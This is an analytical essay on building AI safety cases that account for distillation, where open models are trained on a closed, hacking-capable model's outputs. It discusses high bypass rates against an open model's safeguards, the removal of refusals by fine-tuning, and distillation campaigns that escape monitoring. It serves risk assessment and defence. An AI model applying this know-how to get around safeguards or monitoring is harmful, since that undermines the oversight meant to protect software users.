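In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access later. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists this among its examples of safety measures and mentions limiting API access to vetted users, then expanding it in response to monitoring.

If forbidden distillation doesn't count, a developer can open its service to everyone once it has shown that its safeguards stop dangerous requests and that its weights are secure. It would have no public-safety reason to wait, though it might still restrict access if it thought that competitors copying its model would hurt its business more than the lost sales.

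If the developer counts distillation, then before widening access it also has to ask who could train on the model's answers. Vetting customers should make large campaigns harder, since a distiller would need accounts that pass the checks. Restricting only dangerous subjects isn't enough, because a distiller's model can learn useful parts of a dangerous skill from harmless answers. For example, reserving Mythos 5.1 for vetted users keeps its less restricted answers away from most distillers, but they can still copy much of its general coding and reasoning ability from Fable 5.1, which is the same model with more restrictions.

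Withholding ordinary help with maths and code would heavily burden honest customers for an uncertain gain in safety. A developer that counts distillation in its safety argument may therefore still reasonably release its model widely. Anthropic's policy already requires its risk reports to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Counting student models would add to the risks in that comparison without determining the result.

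On a marginal view, a restriction is most useful when no open model or competing service offers the same capability. The first developer to reach a dangerous new capability would have the strongest reason to widen access slowly, which could give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before an open model distilled from its outputs learns to exploit them. Once similar answers are easy to get elsewhere, restricting its own service would protect fewer people. But if every developer relaxes its restrictions as soon as a competitor does, the least cautious one sets the release date for all of them. A common waiting period for new capabilities could prevent this, though it would require agreement between competitors or a rule from a regulator.

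## How would a safety case that counts distillation be built?

A hypothetical provider is about to offer a closed model that can find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and break into a company's network without human help. It will sell access only through an API, with classifiers and account checks to stop customers from using those abilities. The provider has to argue that this is safe enough, and it has decided to include in its safety case the open models that other people train on the closed model's answers.

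Real models already have abilities like these. The UK AI Security Institute's post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no intentional way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, with their hacking safeguards switched off for the test. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

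### The top claim and its branches

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a safety case about hacking as a tree of claims, along with "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. The tree is used to argue from inability, meaning that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. The imagined provider can't make that argument about its own model, but it can still try to make it about a student.

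Its top claim might be that offering the model for a year won't cause an unacceptable increase in harm from cyberattacks. That breaks into claims about three routes to harm:

- people using the provider's own service
- people using stolen copies of the weights
- people using open models trained on the model's answers

The provider has to show that the harm is acceptable on each route and in total, since three tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one. It also has to show that the list of routes is complete. Requests that another company secretly forwards, as Moonshot allegedly did, belong under the route through the provider's own service.

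Existing safety cases already deal with misuse of the service and theft. For distilled students, the provider has four possible arguments, and any one of them would be enough if it were strong:

- The model's outputs don't transfer the dangerous ability.
- Nobody can gather enough outputs.
- Whoever trains the student will add safeguards that last.
- Open models would soon have the ability anyway.

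### Do the outputs transfer the ability?

The provider can test this by training open models on answers that its own safeguards let through, then giving them the same hacking tests as its own model. Anthropic ran a similar experiment for its August risk report. Earlier, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* fine-tuned gpt-oss, one of the company's open models, to be as capable as possible at hacking and biology, then compared it with other open and closed models. A closed provider could do the same with other companies' open models.

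An experiment on repairing software shows what such a test might find. In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) planted 1,034 vulnerabilities in 80 real software projects and recorded teacher models' successful work on them. They then fine-tuned three open Gemma models on the recordings. The teacher was either OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4-mini or the largest of the three Gemma models. The table shows the percentage of 150 real vulnerabilities that each student repaired. GPT-5.4-mini repaired 74.0%.

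| Student | Before | After, open teacher | After, closed teacher | Gap recovered, closed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.0 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 4, 12B | 8.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 58.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 | 0.92 |

A provider that tested only the 12-billion-parameter student would have seen it recover 12% of the gap, and might have concluded that its own answers taught very little. But the largest student almost caught up with its teacher. The test therefore has to include the strongest open models available, because a distiller can use them.

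The results for the open teacher are just as important, because without them a provider would attribute to its own model improvements that a distiller could have got elsewhere. The largest student gained 6.7 points from its own successful attempts, and the closed teacher's recordings were worth another 8 points, or 12 more repairs out of 150. For the 12-billion-parameter student, the closed teacher added only 0.7 points, and the smallest student did better with the open teacher.

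These tasks are defensive, so they are only a proxy for the ability to attack. Goemans and colleagues would require the provider to explain why a proxy predicts the real skill. Understanding a flaw helps with both repairing and exploiting it, but a working attack takes further steps. The provider can't easily avoid the problem by refusing such requests, because it should want its model to repair software.

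The argument would be convincing if students built on the best open models stayed well below the dangerous level, gained no more than students of open teachers, and stopped improving as the provider added data. One student that reached the dangerous level would defeat it. A small test could easily miss this risk, because Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmful chemistry ability rose with both the teacher's ability and the amount of training data. The provider should also guard its test students as carefully as its own model and delete them afterwards.

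### Could anyone gather enough outputs?

A provider might accept that its answers would teach a student model to hack, but argue that nobody could collect enough of them. Libon and colleagues would have the provider state the total number of queries a distiller can make, the number of different prompts the distiller has, and what the API accepts and returns. The first two numbers differ because a distiller with few good prompts can send each one many times. If the provider leaves out any of this information, nobody can check its claim.

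The provider first trains student models on increasingly large samples, perhaps 500, 5,000 and 50,000 recordings, to find the smallest that produces a dangerous student. Its staff then run mock campaigns of that size, without telling the monitoring team, to see whether the team catches them in time. The argument holds if the team reliably catches campaigns well below the dangerous size.

Published training sets vary greatly in size. *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026) describes a team of seven that trained open models on 164,269 recorded hacking runs and improved their scores on CyberGym, a large set of real vulnerabilities, by an average of 23.76%. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes fine-tuning on only 486 successful runs on practice hacking puzzles, all from open teachers.

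If each run took 40 exchanges, the limit that paper set for its agents in testing, the larger set would need about 6.6 million exchanges. Anthropic has caught campaigns of that size. The smaller set would need fewer than 20,000, not counting failed runs, and a single popular coding tool could produce that much traffic in a day. Training on 486 puzzle solutions probably wouldn't reproduce the imagined model's ability to break into a whole network, but the provider would have to show this with its own model. The argument would fail if even one student model became dangerous after training on a sample too small for the monitoring team to notice.

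### Will the student's developer add safeguards that last?

This is the weakest of the four arguments. The provider can't test what another company will decide, but it can test the safeguards of existing open models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) did this for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Zhipu, but UK AISI and CAISI found similarly weak safeguards in Kimi K3.

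Even the 64% figure overstates the protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be

1 − 0.36³ ≈ 95%.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them under the permissive MIT licence. The delay gave defenders a little time but put no lasting limit on what people could do with the model.

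Even if a more careful developer trained a student to refuse almost every dangerous request, someone else could fine-tune the refusals away. One capable student with removable safeguards is enough to defeat the provider's argument. The provider could support the argument with evidence that students' safeguards survive determined fine-tuning, or that likely distillers keep their students closed and run their own classifiers.

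### Would open models soon have the ability anyway?

This argument is about marginal risk, so the provider needs to know how far open models trail closed ones.

The best public estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking is 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It comes from AISI's July 2026 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, including Claude Opus 4.6. In The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

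AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be close to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 lags by 6 to 7 months, using an index that combines several hacking tests. Epoch AI found that the lag across all kinds of tasks has averaged about four months since January 2026.

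A past lag may not predict the next one. AISI warned that it couldn't tell from its July figure whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 partly settled this in August. Fasano and colleagues say it is strong at building complete attacks, as Mythos Preview was. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. But it still trailed leading closed models, and OpenAI's newer models have since made another jump.

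The difference in ability that a month of lag represents also changes over time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking task a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a four-month lead could reliably complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. Newer models have since improved faster, so four months may now represent a larger difference in ability.

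### Why the measured lag already includes distillation

AISI measured how far open models trailed closed ones, but companies built those open models while closed models were commercially available. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu used American models to train GLM-5.3 in hacking. If so, GLM-5.3 might have trailed by more than 6 or 7 months without the American models. The lag may also reflect past safeguards, if The Decoder is right that Claude's classifiers limited Kimi K3's hacking ability.

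The safety case needs a different number, the months by which the provider's release brings a dangerous open model forward:

months gained = months until it would appear without the provider's model − months until it appears with it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an equally capable open model appears five months after the provider's release. If it would have taken nine months without that release, the release brought it forward by four months, but if it would have taken five and a half, by only half a month. AISI would measure a five-month lag in both cases.

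Distillation may be part of the reason open models lag only slightly behind closed ones. A provider that cites this short lag as proof that its release adds little risk could therefore be using an effect of distillation to justify leaving distillation out of its safety case.

The student test gives a rough estimate of the months gained. The provider trains one student on its own permitted outputs and an otherwise identical one on outputs from the best open teacher. It then divides the difference in their scores by the rate at which open models are improving. If the first student scores 12 points higher and open models improve by 3 points a month, the gain is about four months. A difference of 1.5 points would be a gain of half a month.

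This estimate of the months gained could be too low, because distillers may train better students than the provider does and the open teacher may have learned from closed models. It could also be too high, because a distiller might switch to another closed model if this one weren't available. The provider should therefore use a range. If most of that range is too high to ignore, the argument that open models would soon catch up anyway fails.

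### Estimating the added harm

The four arguments don't have to succeed completely. Each can reduce part of an estimate:

added harm = chance of distillation × months gained × harm per month × share of protection missing

The chance of distillation is the chance that somebody gathers enough outputs, trains a student with the dangerous ability and releases it openly. Harm per month is the harm such a student would cause each month without any safeguards, minus any benefit to defenders. The share of protection missing ranges from 0 for a student with perfect safeguards to 1 for one with none.

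All the numbers in this example are invented. Let one unit be the harm that the unprotected student would do in a month, and suppose that the chance of distillation is 0.6, the months gained are 4, and the share of protection missing is 0.9. Then

added harm = 0.6 × 4 × 1 × 0.9 = 2.16.

Suppose the provider estimates the harm through its own service at 0.6 units. Distillation then adds more than three times as much harm as the route that its safeguards cover. If the release brings the open student forward by only half a month, the result is

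0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.27,

which is less than half the harm through the service.

To reach a verdict, the provider also needs a limit. Suppose it will accept 1.5 units in total and puts the risk from stolen weights at 0.1. With four months gained, the total is 0.6 + 0.1 + 2.16 = 2.86, and the provider shouldn't release the model on these terms. With half a month gained, the total is 0.97, and it can release the model. The verdict changes when the gain is about one and a half months.

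The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were in the first calculation:

| Changed assumption | Added harm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 2.86 |
| Chance of distillation 0.3 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| Months gained 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Harm per month 0.25 | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| Share of protection missing 0.64 | 1.54 | 2.24 |

Halving the chance of distillation still leaves the total above the limit, and so does treating the most favourable result for GLM-5.3's safeguards as real protection. The provider should therefore put most of its effort into estimating the months gained and the harm per month.

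Experts disagree widely about the harm per month. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) provided GLM-5.3 with security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model built attacks that worked on six recent versions of the browser. The attacks could have stolen files and passwords from a user who merely loaded a malicious page.

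Lambert (2026) takes a calmer view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He had argued that an accidental open release of Mythos Preview in April would have left the world "more or less fine", with security incidents rising faster but no sudden break. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities came to light in October, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous about it. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox example, the attacker still has to get people to visit the page.

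The harm also won't be the same every month. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. An open model released before they have fixed those flaws can do more damage than one released afterwards, so the first month gained may matter more than the fourth. A better estimate would add up the harm month by month.

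Goemans and colleagues described the threshold in their template in words because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. That is a good reason not to treat 2.16 as a measurement. The calculation is more useful for finding which uncertainty could change the decision. In this example, a provider that can't tell half a month from four months doesn't have a convincing safety case, however good the classifiers on its service are.

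The provider could still stage the release, starting with vetted defenders, but it would need to repeat the calculation before opening the service to everyone.

### When to reopen the case

Several of these estimates could be out of date within months. A dynamic safety case is one that the developer keeps revising as the evidence changes. Buhl and colleagues say that more research is needed on when and how to update a case after release.

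Goemans and colleagues include an early version of the idea. Because nobody can list every new kind of cyberattack in advance, they ask for evidence that the developer will monitor its model, the ways people use it and the wider threat. They also ask for a written procedure for revising the case, and for evidence that the developer will respond effectively to new risks. For distillation, that procedure could connect particular events to the estimates they affect:

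| Event | What the provider should estimate again |
|---|---|
| The provider detects a campaign aimed at coding or hacking skills | Chance of distillation |
| Someone releases a much stronger open base model | How much a student can learn |
| Researchers find a way to train on far fewer examples | How many outputs a distiller needs |
| The provider changes what its API returns | How much each output teaches |
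| An open model comes close to the dangerous level | Months gained |
| A competitor offers an equally capable closed model | Months gained |
| An open developer shows that its safeguards resist fine-tuning | Share of protection missing |
| Attackers cause serious damage with an open model | Harm per month |

Some events could strengthen the safety case. For example, if a dangerous open model appears that was clearly built without using anything from the provider, continuing to offer the closed model may add little risk. The provider would still need to check that the closed model's outputs couldn't make the next open model more dangerous.

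The provider needs to choose these triggers before release, when it has less commercial reason to dismiss them. It also needs to set them early, because it can't recall a student model once it is released. After Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, other companies had about two weeks before anyone could download the weights.

Suppose a review and the resulting changes take two months, and open models improve at the rate AISI estimated in February, with the length of task they can complete doubling every 4.7 months. That length would grow by a factor of 2^(2/4.7) ≈ 1.34 during the two months, so the provider would have to start the review when an open model could complete tasks about three quarters as long as the dangerous ones. Since progress has been faster than that estimate, starting even earlier would be sensible.

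### Students the provider never sees

The provider can test an open student once somebody releases it, but a company, criminal group or government may keep one private. A private student would reach fewer people than an open one, though its users might be more skilled. The estimate above doesn't include private students, so the provider should at least say so and judge that risk separately.

Mock distillation campaigns run by the provider's own staff help estimate how many real ones it misses. If its monitoring team catches 80% of the mock campaigns and has found four real ones, there may have been about five real campaigns in all. But this assumes real distillers are as easy to catch as the staff. They may be harder to catch if, for example, they buy saved conversations from a customer and never send the provider a request.

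Even when a student model is public, the provider usually can't tell how much the student learned from the provider's answers, as with Kimi K3. The provider's logs also don't cover later students that other people train on the first student's outputs.

Saved answers also remain useful as open models improve. A distiller whose first student disappoints could use the same answers to train a stronger base model the next year. In the experiment by Lbath and colleagues, recorded outputs from the same closed teacher improved the largest student far more than the smaller ones. A reassuring student test therefore covers only the base models that exist when the provider runs it, and the provider may be unable to withdraw the answers when a better base model appears.
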